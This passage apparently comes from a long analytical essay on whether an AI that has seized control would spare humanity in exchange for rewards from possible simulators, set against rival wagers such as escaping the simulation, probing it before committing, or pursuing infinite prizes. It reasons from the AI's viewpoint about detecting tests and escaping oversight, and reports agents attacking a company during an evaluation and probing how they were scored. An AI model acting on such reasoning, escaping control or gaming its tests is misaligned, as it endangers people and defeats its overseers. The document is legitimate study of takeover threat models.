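The same point holds for the size of the world in general. An AI on its own should spare humanity if 9.9 × 10^-7 is greater than *V* × Δ*p*, where *V* is the rival's prize in universes and Δ*p* is how much sparing people lowers the chance of winning it. If *N* copies in *N* similar worlds make the same choice, the condition becomes

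*N* × 9.9 × 10^-7 > *N* × *V* × Δ*p*

and *N* cancels out. An AI that discovered a googol of copies of itself would have far more at stake, but the same option would still be better.

The ranking can change only if the deal and the rival affect different numbers of worlds. Suppose a choice affects *N*₁ worlds through the deal and *N*₂ through the rival. The AI should compare *N*₁ × 9.9 × 10^-7 with *N*₂ × *V* × Δ*p*. If sparing people lowers the rival's expected value by only 10^-12 of a universe in each world, the deal is better by a factor of almost a million when *N*₁ and *N*₂ are equal. If the rival affects a million times as many worlds as the deal, the rival is slightly better.

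Differences between these numbers are easy to imagine but also easy to count twice. If a rival wager depends on physics that only one universe in a thousand has, it can succeed in only a thousandth of the worlds. But the AI has probably already included this in the wager's chance of success.

Simulated copies of the AI seem to favour the deal, but adding more copies doesn't increase the total reward. For each AI in base reality there may be a thousand in simulations. Those copies can't win a rival wager that needs real galaxies, because the simulators will stop them if they harm people. However, they share whatever the simulators are prepared to give, so running more simulations only makes each AI more likely to think that it is in one.

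| What increases | Effect on the deal | Effect on the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds like this one | Grows in proportion | Grows in proportion | Ranking unchanged |
| Size of every universe, with a reward that is a fixed share | Grows in proportion | Grows in proportion | Ranking unchanged |
| Size of every universe, with a reward of ten planets | Reward stays the same while delay costs more | Grows in proportion | Favours the rival |
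| Number of simulations, with the same total reward | None | None | Ranking unchanged |
| Number of universes that only the rival can affect | None | Grows in proportion | Favours the rival |

Dai's wager is the clearest example of the last row. If the AI could influence universes in which nobody rewards mercy, and these were much larger or more numerous than the others, the deal would matter very little by comparison. The deal would still hold if sparing people had no effect on the AI's influence there.

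### Giving complex worlds less weight

An AI might use measure to keep the largest universe it can imagine from dominating its decisions. A standard measure gives each universe a weight of about 2^-*k*, where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest program that would generate it. But a universe's size can grow much faster than its weight shrinks, because a very short program can produce a very large number. Suppose a richer universe takes 1,000 more bits to describe than ours, so that it has about 10^-301 times our weight. If it has room for a googolplex times as many paperclips, the AI's expected gain is still a googolplex divided by only 10^301.

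The result changes if the AI also divides each universe's weight among the places inside it. Picking out one of *M* places takes about log₂ *M* more bits, so each place gets 1/*M* of the universe's weight. The richer universe then counts for 10^-301 of ours in total, however many paperclips it holds. An AI that values paperclips by these weights has bounded utility. As one reader told Dai, our world may already have much more than 1/3^^^3 of the total measure, which would limit what anyone could gain elsewhere.

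Dai answered that the gain could still be large. Under many ways of assigning weight within a universe, more than 99 per cent of a universe limited to 10^120 operations would contain nothing of value, so filling a richer one might be a hundred times better. Another participant thought the ratio would shrink towards one if Dai averaged over many ways of assigning weight. The participant also argued that richer universes seem much harder to influence except through trade, and that agents everywhere would compete for influence over the places they valued most. If a universe is a hundred times as valuable but the AI must give up a hundred times as much to influence it, the AI has no reason to prefer it to its own.

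Weights of this kind restrain an AI only if they are part of its goals. A maximiser is still fanatical if it uses measure as a probability and then counts every paperclip equally, or if it is unsure which approach is right and adds up the two answers. Dai prefers a "moral parliament", in which each way of assigning weight gets influence according to its plausibility, so that none can dominate just by producing larger numbers.

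Measure can also weaken the deal. In a passage Matolcsi quotes, Soares allows that the AI is in simulations to some degree, but thinks the degree is probably small compared with "raw physics". *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) illustrates how this could happen. Locating a simulated person might require specifying that she is on planet 5,381,320,108, in compartment 82,201, in simulation 861. The numbers are invented, but picking out one combination from that many takes about 58 bits. If her description otherwise matched that of a person on the original Earth, she would have roughly 4 × 10^17 times less weight than that person.

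This is a serious problem for an AI that bases its decision on how likely it is to be simulated. It is less serious for an AI that cares about paperclips everywhere and reasons evidentially, because that AI would consider the weight of the planets it receives, which are in the simulators' own universe. But if humans survive in only a tiny share of reality, those planets have little weight too.

### Why a richer future means more simulations

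Tomasik's main subject is a different kind of fanaticism. Some altruists believe that effects on the far future are so important that helping anyone now hardly matters except as a means to them. He argues that simulations make the difference much smaller. Help aimed at the far future succeeds only in base reality, because most simulations will probably end early. Help for those alive now also works in every simulation detailed enough to include them. He writes the ratio of long-term to short-term value as

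*L*/*S* = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

- *T* is how much more it matters to affect a given amount of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control.
- *D* is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future.
- *E* is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and *N* is the amount that an average civilisation's computers will eventually produce.
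- *F* is the share of that future experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to colonise space.

Without simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio grows in proportion to *N*. With them, the ratio cannot exceed *T* × *D* / *F*, however large *N* becomes, because a richer future also contains more simulated Earths. Tomasik sets *T* at 10^4, *D* at 10^-3 and *F* at 10^-6, and suggests that *E*/*N* may be below 10^-30. The far future then matters about 10^7 times as much as the near term. If *F* were zero and *E*/*N* were 10^-30, the ratio would be 10^31.

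Tomasik says these inputs are guesses. He thinks the share of computing that goes to such simulations could be nearly 100 per cent or less than 10^-15. If *F* covered the same range, the ratio would run from about 10 to 10^16. He expects the far future to matter more in the end, but by much less than its most enthusiastic supporters believe.

He also considers the objection that there might be no simulations, in which case the far future would regain its full advantage. He answers that one should average the two kinds of value separately. Even a modest chance of a world with many simulated copies greatly raises the average value of short-term help, because such help is worth so much in that world. If that chance is 1 per cent, the ratio rises from 10^7 to about 10^9, still far below 10^31.

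Tomasik was writing about charity, but a similar argument applies to an AI that has taken over. Sparing humanity resembles short-term help, because it can be worthwhile even in a brief simulation. A rival wager that needs the resources of base reality resembles help for the far future. But if the AI thinks a civilisation could achieve more in base reality, it should also think that such a civilisation could run more simulated takeovers and offer more in return for sparing humanity. If the simulators devote a fixed share of their resources to the deal, imagining a larger universe doesn't by itself make the rival wager look better than the deal.

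This may hold even for bets on unlimited computation. Tomasik considers a base reality with so much computing power that its inhabitants simulate whole universes from beginning to end. He argues that civilisations inside those universes would run short simulations of their own, and that most copies of us would be in those short simulations. An AI that bets on physics with no limits should therefore take into account that it is more likely to be in a simulation if it is right about the physics. But a fanatical AI can imagine a prize that exists only where nobody runs simulations, and Tomasik's limit doesn't apply to it. His averaging doesn't help either, because it assumes that the far future has much the same value with simulations as without them.

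### Trade between universes

Agents in different universes might also divide up the work. *Universes can specialize*, a post from April 2026, argues that each universe should produce whatever it makes most efficiently compared with the others. If our universe is good for making diamonds and another is good for making paperclips, a paperclip maximiser here could fill its galaxies with diamonds and expect a diamond lover in the other universe to make paperclips. Each agent would simulate other universes to find out what their inhabitants want and whether they cooperate.

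Readers objected that nobody can benefit from goods that never arrive. The reply was that the argument depends on caring about what happens in other universes, so it can apply to an AI that wants paperclips to exist anywhere, but not to one that cares only about itself. Another reader pointed out that the traders would need to have different values and learn what each other's values were. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the experts quoted in the post, thought that people who work on acausal trade already accepted its main claim.

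The post mentions that some agents may want a small structure in many universes, without caring how the rest is used. Matolcsi's payers have such a preference, since they want a living Earth in worlds that AIs have conquered. An AI could satisfy them with a small share of its resources, even if it was turning everything else into diamonds.

But the price might fall. The post argues that if someone will pay a great deal for a small object in our universe, everyone here who could make it will compete until the price is barely above the cost. An AI that has conquered its world has no competitors there. But if the payers don't mind which of many similar worlds they save, the AIs in those worlds are in effect competing for the same payment. If competition reduced the payment from Greenblatt's 100 times the cost to twice the cost, a proportional rival worth just over one universe on average would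 crowd out the deal. Payers who wanted to save all of those worlds would have to keep their offer well above cost.

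## Wagers on escaping or influencing a simulation

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation might try to escape instead of waiting for the simulators to reward it. This wager conflicts with the simulator deal more directly than any other, because both appeal only to an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation. Escaping could also gain the AI much more. The simulators might offer it ten planets or some thousands of galaxies, but an AI that escaped might take control of their whole universe.

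In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai lists four ways simulated beings might leave a simulation. They might exploit a flaw in the software or hardware that runs it, or a flaw in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might also let them out for moral reasons, or for other reasons, such as wanting someone to talk to or play with. Dai doesn't assign probabilities to these, and nobody knows enough about possible simulators to do so.

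In the deal, simulators offer to let the AI out if it spares people. An AI that broke their rules to look for a flaw in the simulation would presumably lower its chance of being let out, so it would have to weigh one way of escaping against the other. Dai also considers unintended simulations, where nobody could let the AI out or reward it for mercy. An AI in one of these could escape only through a flaw in whatever was running it.

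### Binding first or investigating first

Under Matolcsi's rule, the AI must bind itself before testing whether it is in a simulation. This rule covers building successors clever enough to see through the deception, running calculations that the AI expects to strain the simulators' computers, and colonising space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to simulate a much larger world. An AI that has just taken over would want to do all of these anyway, so until it binds itself it can do little except keep the Earth stable and work on its promise.

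The deal requires an AI to bind itself before it investigates much. Escape seems to require the opposite order, because an AI can't exploit a flaw in a machine it knows nothing about. The search that Dai proposes involves far more investigation than the deal allows before an AI has bound itself.

An AI that starts to investigate also loses its reason to spare people, almost regardless of what it finds. Simulators who followed Matolcsi's terms would step in when they noticed the investigation. If nobody steps in, the AI has strong evidence that no such simulators are watching. If they are watching but have decided to wait, the AI has already forfeited the reward. The simulators could still give some reward to AIs that investigated and then spared people, but then an AI would risk little by investigating, and one in base reality could find out where it was before deciding whether to spare people.

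The tests would not have to be very good to ruin such a lenient offer. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely to be in base reality or in a simulation that offers ten planets for sparing the Earth, and it runs a test that base reality always passes. If more than one simulation in ten also passes, the AI should still spare people after its own world passes. If the test catches more than nine simulations in ten, the AI should take the Earth after a pass, and people in base reality would be killed.

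The two orders lead to different results depending on where the AI is. The table includes an indifferent simulation, whose makers don't care what happens to the humans.

| | Base reality | Merciful simulation | Indifferent simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind, then investigate | The universe, less the cost of sparing people | The simulators' reward | A chance of escape later |
| Investigate, then decide | The whole universe | Nothing, unless the AI escapes before the simulators stop it | A chance of escape sooner |

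In base reality, people survive if the AI binds itself first and probably die if it investigates first.

### How likely escape would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI assigns a probability of 80 per cent to base reality and 10 per cent to each kind of simulation. If it spares people in base reality, it loses 10^-8 of a universe, as before. The merciful simulators give it 10^-5 of a universe, so the expected reward is 10^-6, the same as with Greenblatt's figures.

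If escape is impossible, binding first gains the AI 10^-6 of a universe on average and loses it 8 × 10^-9, so it is better by 9.92 × 10^-7. Now suppose that an AI that investigates first has a chance *e* of escaping from the merciful simulation before anyone stops it, and that escape is worth *V* universes. Suppose also, for the moment, that the order makes no difference in an indifferent simulation. Investigating first is then better if

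0.1 × *e* × *V* > 9.92 × 10^-7

or, in other words, if *e* × *V* is above about 10^-5. If the prize is one universe, the AI needs a chance of escape of about one in 100,000. If the prize is 1,000 universes, one in 100 million is enough, and for 10^22 universes the figure is one in 10^27.

The chance of success may be even lower than one in 100,000, because the simulators would have the resources of a universe and would be watching for exactly this behaviour from an AI just clever enough to take over a planet. But nobody could be confident that the chance was below one in 10^27, and a fanatical AI can always imagine a larger prize. An agent with bounded utility is much easier to deter. If its utility for *x* universes is *x* / (*x* + 1), it would need at least about a one in 100,000 chance of success to take the wager, however large the prize.

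One of Matolcsi's suggestions is to simulate some Earths in unusually small universes, so that the AI suspects that the world outside is vastly bigger and that its simulators could easily spare the resources to reward it. This could make a fanatical AI more inclined to bet on escaping, because a bigger outside world would also give it more to gain.

The calculation so far leaves out what the AI could do with its reward. On these figures, it would own the equivalent of 200,000 galaxies in the simulators' universe, which it could use to pursue an even larger prize, such as influence over a universe whose inhabitants are simulating the simulators. If its chance of winning that prize is *f*, the comparison depends on *e* − *f* instead of *e*. When *f* is at least as large as *e*, investigating first is never the better choice, however large the prize is.

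An AI that lived openly in the outer world, with the resources of galaxies and billions of years to think, would seem better placed to win the prize than one that had to outwit its simulators before they could react. This argument is weaker if the prize is the simulators' own universe, which they would presumably protect as carefully from an AI they had let out as from one still in the simulation. The AI they let out might also have promised not to take it.

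### What the AI gives up by binding first

There is a good case that the AI gives up very little. Once it has made a binding promise, Matolcsi's terms let it conquer everything except the Earth, build smarter successors and have them look for signs of a simulation. He expects the AI to grow more confident that its world is real as it expands, since simulators would be unlikely to create so much, but by then it will already have made the promise. In a merciful simulation it wouldn't need to investigate, because the simulators would reveal themselves.

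The Earth is also of little use for escaping a simulation. An escape would depend mostly on understanding the machine running the simulation or the machine's makers, and turning one more simulated planet into simulated computers would add almost nothing to that understanding.

Delay could be a bigger loss. To keep its promise, the AI must ensure that none of its successors ever breaks it, which means solving much the same problem its human makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs, and a careful AI would do much of this work anyway. If the work did delay its expansion, the reward in this example would make up for about 125 years of delay using his estimate of the losses to aliens, or about 6,000 years using Ord's estimate, which leaves aliens out.

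A much shorter delay might be too long in an indifferent simulation. Tomasik expects most simulations to end early, and makers who wanted only to see how an AI takes over might end the simulation as soon as the AI had done so. If half of these simulations ended while the AI was still binding itself, binding itself first would halve its chance of escaping from them. For an AI pursuing a very large prize, that loss could outweigh everything it would gain from the deal.

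The promise may have other drawbacks. It must last for at least a billion years and bind minds that will understand the world far better than the one that made it. The AI also has to make the promise when it knows least, because the offer lapses once the AI is smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. Most agents would rather keep such a choice open.

An AI that rewrites its own goals could also damage them by mistake, and in base reality it might then waste the universe. In this example, an added risk of about one in 800,000 would cancel its whole gain from the deal. The added risk is smaller if the AI was going to alter itself anyway, but it would be choosing to do so before it could build anything smarter to check the work.

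Finally, the promise might forbid the AI from trying to escape. If simulators ended the simulation because the AI was investigating it, everyone inside would die, so an AI that had sincerely promised never to harm people might have to avoid any investigation that carried this risk. Matolcsi's terms don't discuss this problem. A promise only not to attack people or take their planet would let the AI keep investigating, but a promise to protect them from the consequences of all its actions might require it to give up on escape. A fanatical AI would care much more about this difference than about losing the Earth, so simulators who wanted it to accept the deal would have reason to choose the narrower promise.

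### Whether simulators could keep an AI unsure

The deal also depends on the AI being unable to tell, when it decides, whether it is in a simulation. Soares has argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to deceive about this. He was criticising a plan to keep an AI obedient by training it in simulations, so that after its release it would still suspect that its makers were testing it.

He expects reality to differ from the developers' simulations in ways they could not hide. Reality would be the first place the AI had seen that was large enough to explain how it and its makers came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than the AI. It would also respond to the AI's actions in ways that are hard to fake. For example, if the AI made brilliant trades on a stock market, people might make a billion trades in response within a day, and developers could not imitate that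 much human intelligence.

The laws of physics are another clue to whether our world is simulated. Soares thinks they are so simple that a world like ours may need no simulator to explain it. The video game *Minecraft*, by contrast, is full of arbitrary details that point to human designers.

Developers might try to get round this by giving the AI false memories of having checked. Soares grants that this is possible in principle. But the AI would keep doubting what it saw only if it knew that people tampered with its mind, and if it knew that, it would take precautions. For example, it could use the answer to a hard calculation throughout its thinking, so that a false answer would cause errors elsewhere. Soares believes that anyone who understood a mind well enough to defeat every precaution could use that knowledge to build a friendly AI, and wouldn't need to fool it.

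*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, comes to the same conclusion and adds that current AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. AIs may also try to learn how a test works. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to want to understand how the test scored them. That does not show fanaticism, because an agent with modest aims also does better if it knows how it is scored.

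Soares's argument is strongest when the AI is smarter than its simulators, but in Matolcsi's plan the simulators are far more capable than the AI. They could have the resources for a billion intelligent traders, or use real planets instead. The AI also has to decide early, before it can carry out its most demanding checks.

In the 2024 debate, Soares still thought that even superintelligent simulators would struggle to fool another superintelligence without interfering heavily with its checks, and that such interference would make their offer look more like a threat. But he conceded that they could avoid this by using a real AI built by aliens.

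Tomasik's point about physics is a reason to give simulated worlds little weight even if they look perfect, so better engineering doesn't address it. Another participant argued, much as Tomasik does, that it takes more information to pick out a simulated world than a real one. Matolcsi replied that a distant planet on which the simulators had let life evolve would be no harder to pick out than the Earth.

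If Soares is right, an AI that grows more confident its world is real will give up the deal long before it gives up on escape. With the figures used above, the deal is worthwhile only if the AI thinks the chance that it is in a merciful simulation is above about one in 1,000. A fanatical AI would still work on escaping at odds of one in a trillion if the possible gain were large enough. Evidence that its world was real could therefore leave it still trying to escape but with no reason to spare anyone.

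Even a successful escape would not settle whether the AI was still in a simulation. *The Reverse Basilisk* points out that an AI that discovers it has been living in a simulation has learned that somebody can make them, which gives it more reason to suspect that the next world is simulated too. If it found people there, it would have to decide again whether to spare them, and somebody outside that world might be watching.

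### Whether investigating could end the simulation

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene warns that experiments to test whether we are in a simulation could cause the simulators to switch it off. Physicists had proposed looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene argues that such an experiment might show that we are in a simulation but could never show that we aren't, because any normal observation could be part of the program. He compares it to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded, where a clear answer would kill you and you would learn little from surviving.

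Greene suggests that historians could use simulations to study how events might have gone differently, for instance how world wars affected political systems. If the inhabitants discovered they were simulated and history changed course as a result, the simulation would no longer show what would have happened in the real world, and its makers might stop it to save computing power. He adds that even a 0.001 per cent chance of destroying the world would stop physicists from running a collider experiment unless the benefits were extreme.

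Others think the danger is slight. Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that any realistic civilisation would wonder about simulations, so simulators must expect simulated ones to do so and can't panic whenever one does. Greene agrees that philosophising is safe because people in base reality would do it too, but he worries about experiments that give a result nobody in base reality could get.

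In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) argue that even those experiments are safe, partly because the simulators might be in a simulation themselves. If there are three levels of reality, counting base reality, a randomly chosen simulated world has an even chance of having simulators who are also simulated, and the chance is higher with more levels. Such simulators might want to know what happens when people discover they are in a simulation, and might even switch off worlds that seemed unlikely to discover it.

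They also argue that the discovery would hardly affect ordinary life. People would still have wars and climate change to deal with, and someone who wanted to be a social worker would still want to be one. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that has just conquered the Earth. Whether it is in a simulation may determine what it does with the planet, so the discovery could change history enormously. But simulators studying AI takeovers might be running the simulation to see how the AI responds to that discovery.

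Greene's warning also assumes that the harm of the world ending would far outweigh the benefit of knowing the truth. That is true for people, but a paperclip maximiser that counts only real paperclips loses nothing except its chance of escaping when an indifferent simulation ends. An AI that wanted to survive, or that counted simulated paperclips, would have more reason to be careful. If it valued the indifferent simulation as much as a real universe, a one in 100,000 chance of the simulation being switched off would be as bad for it as losing the simulators' whole expected payment. Binding itself first wouldn't remove that risk, so it would have a reason not to investigate at all, though a fanatical AI would still investigate for a large enough prize.

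An AI might instead try to influence which simulations exist. One reader of Matolcsi's proposal suggested that an AI that had wiped out humanity could simulate its own early life many times, in worlds where nothing bad happened to it for killing people. A young AI might then think it was more likely to be in one of those simulations than in one run by humans. Matolcsi replied that running the simulations would take few resources, but that the AI would also have to offer a larger reward than the humans did. Some people would give many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give more than one planet for it.

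A thought experiment by Greene shows another problem with this plan. Margaret has written a program that simulates her past life millions of times. To prevent simulations inside simulations, the program ends any in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. If she decides to run it, the other Margarets have presumably decided the same for the same reasons, so she is almost certainly a simulation and about to die. Evidential decision theory therefore tells her not to run it. Causal decision theory may give no stable answer, because running the program looks more dangerous the more she leans towards it and safer the more she leans against it. An AI that planned to simulate its own youth would be in much the same position.

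Greene's argument also applies to a human civilisation that planned to simulate AI takeovers. He concludes that a rational civilisation has strong reason not to simulate its own past, and that we should take this as evidence that we are not in such a simulation. If he is right, the simulations that the deal depends on are less likely to exist, and an AI should discount the offer. The survivors could reduce the danger by using real planets under a false sky, since these would not create the unlimited nesting of simulations that worries him.

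## When rival wagers conflict or have no defined expected value

An AI has to choose one course of action based on all its wagers, and some of them favour opposite actions. Adding up expected values breaks down when a prize is infinite, and it can break down even when every prize is finite, if there is no limit to their size. An agent fanatical enough to turn down the simulator deal may therefore be unable to choose any action by its own method.

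### When every action is worth infinity

Suppose an AI thinks it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless life and values that life at infinity. A trillionth of infinity is still infinity, so trying for that life seems better than any number of planets the simulators could offer. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true.

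He starts with someone who tosses a fair coin and resolves to believe in God only if it lands heads. This halves the chance of salvation, but half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as resolving to believe straight away. The same holds for someone who will believe only if a die lands on six, or only if a meteor passes through the side of a mountain by quantum tunnelling. Plans that leave the choice to chance are called mixed strategies.

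Hájek then shows that the coin is unnecessary. Whatever people do, even if they go for a beer or take up devil worship, there is some chance that they will end up believing in God. Every action then has infinite expected value, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one to another. Hájek concludes that infinite utilities of this simple kind would make all practical reasoning useless.

The same tie affects an AI that has taken over. It might find a way to live for ever after sparing humanity, after killing everyone, or after a thousand years of making corkscrews. If endless life has infinite value, all three are worth the same, and ten extra planets change nothing because infinity plus ten is still infinity. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer either killing people or sparing them.

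*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* replies to Hájek that an unbeliever can choose a mixed strategy more than once. Someone who will believe only if a die lands on six still faces the wager after any other result, and can keep rolling until belief is almost certain. Repeated choices would endanger humanity, since only the decision to kill people is final. If an AI settled the tie at random every year, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, people would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and one chance in 23,000 of surviving a millennium. A binding promise to spare humanity would remove the danger, but the AI would have no more reason to make it than to refuse.

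### Taking the likeliest route to the prize

To break the tie, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that if several actions might win the same infinite prize, the agent should take the one most likely to win it. Hájek finds this plausible, though he points out that Pascal never said it. Schlesinger's rule excludes the coin and the die, and few people would hesitate to choose a 99.9999 per cent chance of an infinite prize over a 0.0001 per cent chance.

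If an AI has an infinite rival wager, such as a chance at endless life, the rule makes sparing humanity depend entirely on how doing so affects the AI's chance of winning that wager. The AI should kill people if sparing them lowered that chance by even one in a googolplex, even if the simulators offered a billion universes for their lives. If sparing them raised the chance by the same amount, perhaps because the AI could continue its search in the simulators' universe, it should do so even if that meant giving up almost anything finite. The simulators' finite reward would matter for its own sake only if sparing people had exactly zero effect on the chance of endless life.

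An AI would also have to decide when two endless lives are equally valuable. Hájek describes a rule by Peter Vallentyne, under which one action is better than another if its running total of value eventually becomes higher and stays higher. By this rule, an AI that will think at a constant rate forever should avoid a year's delay, because it would always remain a year's thoughts behind. Another method divides the running total by the time elapsed and compares the long-run averages. Neither a year's delay nor any finite reward changes that average.

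The averaging method would also remove one of the rival wagers, Dyson's hibernation. A hibernating mind is awake less and less, so its average number of thoughts per year falls towards zero. An AI that judged endless lives by their average would value hibernation no more than an ordinary death, whereas under Vallentyne's rule hibernation is better than any finite life.

### Rewarders who want opposite things

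Pascal considered one God, but critics since Diderot have pointed out that other gods might also offer infinite rewards. An AI that might be in a simulation has the same problem with the simulation's possible makers. One maker might give endless life to an AI that spares humanity. Another might want to study worlds without people, and give endless life to an AI that kills everyone. If each maker has some chance of existing, both actions have infinite expected value.

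Punishments make the calculation worse. Suppose each maker also punishes disobedience for ever.

| | Maker who wants humans spared | Maker who wants them killed | Neither maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare humanity | Endless reward | Endless punishment | Ordinary result |
| Kill humanity | Endless punishment | Endless reward | Ordinary result |

The expected value of each action is now infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This is true whether the reward has a 90 per cent chance and the punishment a 10 per cent chance, or the reverse.

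Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, avoids these sums by never giving any outcome an infinite value. He instead compares two outcomes relative to a third, worse one, called the base-point. Salvation is infinitely better than a comfortable life if the agent would trade the comfortable life for a gamble between salvation and the base-point, however small the chance of salvation. The agent then gives the best outcome a value of 1, gives 0 to anything infinitely worse, and chooses the action with the highest expected value on that scale.

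If God has a 1 per cent chance of existing, resolving to believe is worth 0.01 on this scale and tossing a coin to decide is worth 0.005, so resolving to believe is better. Bartha's theory therefore supports Schlesinger's tie-breaker. The theory keeps the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity, which requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the middle one.

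When two gods offer equal rewards, Bartha's rule is to follow the more probable one. Under this rule, an AI would spare humanity if it gave the merciful maker three chances in a trillion and the opposed maker one in a trillion, and had no other infinite wagers. But infinite rewards could also come from impersonal sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention "supreme pleasure machines" that give rewards regardless of what anybody believes, and an AI's scheme for endless life is the same kind of source.

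All three possibilities can go into one comparison. Let *q* be the chance that the merciful maker exists and *r* the chance that the opposed maker does. Let *d* be the amount by which sparing people lowers the chance of winning endless life through physics. If the chances are small enough to add together, the AI should spare humanity when

*q* − *r* > *d*

In the example, *q* − *r* is two in a trillion, or 2 × 10^-12. Suppose sparing people reduces the scheme's chance of success by a hundred-millionth of its value. If the AI thinks the scheme has one chance in a million of working, sparing people lowers that chance by only 10^-14, so it spares them. If it thinks the scheme has one chance in a thousand, sparing them lowers the chance by 10^-11, so it kills them. Nobody knows any of these probabilities, and they may not have definite values. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and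 Explorations*, include imprecise and undefined probabilities among the problems for Pascal's wager. An AI that could say only that *r* was between 10^-15 and 10^-9 would not know which side of the inequality was larger.

### Different sizes of reward and punishment

When both makers reward and punish equally, Bartha uses endless punishment as the base-point and still favours the more probable maker. The result can change if only one of them punishes. Bartha proposes the Parallax Postulate, under which an agent treats two outcomes as equally good if both are infinitely better than a third outcome that is itself better than the base-point. He compares them to two stars so distant that both seem fixed. In his examples with endless punishment, he likewise counts every other outcome as equally good, because nobody would risk hell even for heaven.

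On this view, as Bartha points out, an agent should follow a god who punishes unbelievers rather than one who only rewards believers, even if the generous god is much more probable. This is bad for the simulator deal, which relies mainly on rewards. If the AI also imagined a maker who would torment it forever for sparing people, it would kill them to avoid that risk, however improbable such a maker was. An AI that refused on principle to give in to threats would escape this conclusion. So would an AI that thought endless reward infinitely better than an ordinary life even when hell was the alternative, because it would go back to comparing the two probabilities.

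Rewards can differ too. Bartha imagines one god, Argle, who offers an endless life with a large but finite amount of happiness at every moment, and another, Bargle, whose followers are infinitely happy at every moment. If the base-point is an ordinary life, the Parallax Postulate makes the two rewards equally good, so the agent follows the more probable god. Without the postulate, an agent may prefer any chance of Bargle's heaven to the certainty of Argle's. Bartha thinks this preference is more reasonable for an angel who already lives forever. Similarly, an AI that had secured an endless life might be willing to gamble on a better one, so it could still be dangerous to humans after winning one infinite wager.

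*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) replaces the usual infinity with surreal numbers. This system, devised by John Conway, contains all the ordinary numbers together with infinite and infinitely small ones that obey the familiar rules of arithmetic. The simplest infinite number, ω, is larger than every whole number, but ω + 1 is larger still, half of ω is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is zero. A coin that pays ω on heads and 10,000 on tails is therefore better than one that pays ω on heads and nothing on tails, whereas the two are tied under the ordinary infinity.

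Under this theory, an action with a 90 per cent chance of ω and a 10 per cent chance of −ω has a defined expected value of 0.8ω. The simulators' ten planets count only as a tie-breaker. If sparing people lowered the chance of winning ω universes by one in a googol, the AI would lose ω divided by a googol in expected universes, which is more than any finite reward. The AI could still accept the deal if the chance fell by an infinitely small amount. For example, a reduction of 1/ω² would lose it only 1/ω of a universe in expectation.

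The surreal numbers have no largest infinity, so a big enough prize can still overcome any ordinary difference in probability. Chen and Rubio give an example in which a god with a 10 per cent chance of existing outweighs one with a 50 per cent chance by offering a reward of a higher order of infinity. An AI in this position would keep looking for higher orders, much as a simpler fanatical agent keeps looking for larger finite prizes. Hájek sees a dilemma here for any version of Pascal's wager. If adding to a prize can't improve it, different chances of winning it tend to tie, and if adding to it can improve it, some other prize will always make it look negligible. (Bartha thinks that his method escapes the dilemma, because it uses only comparisons between outcomes.)

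Chen and Rubio also consider gods who give a better heaven to better followers. Someone might give Zeus a 60 per cent chance of existing and Athena 40 per cent, but expect to follow Zeus poorly and Athena well. Following Athena can then be the better choice. The same reasoning could count against sparing humanity, because killing everyone is quick, while a promise to protect them might have to last for ever. If the AI gave itself only a one-in-five chance of keeping the promise, a three-in-a-trillion chance of a merciful maker would be worth 0.6 in a trillion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a maker who wanted people dead would be worth more, if the AI was sure it could kill them.

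### Finite prizes with no upper limit

Ruling out infinite prizes would not solve the problem, because the St Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff even though every prize is finite. Peter de Blanc, then a mathematician at Temple University, proved that a broad class of idealised AIs would face the same problem in every choice.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) is about an agent that doesn't know how its environment works. The agent gives some probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities may shrink as the rules get more complicated, but each must stay above a positive lower limit that a program could calculate. The agent's utility is also computable and has no ceiling. De Blanc shows that the expected utility of any untested action is then a sum with infinitely many terms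 of size 1 or more, so it never settles on a finite value.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose one lists all programs in order and records the largest number that any of the first *n* will output. No computable formula can stay ahead of this record for ever. If one did, some program in the list could use it to output a number larger than the record that includes that program's own output. The probabilities can shrink only at a computable rate, so the record exceeds 1 divided by the probability infinitely often. Each time, some rule has a payoff greater than 1 divided by its probability, which adds at least 1 to the sum.

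Pascal's mugging works the same way, because the stranger can make the claim vastly larger without making its description much longer. A leverage penalty would block it, but the agents in de Blanc's proof don't apply one.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly general AI. If the agent's utility has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the agent's utility also has no lower bound, the expected utility is always undefined.

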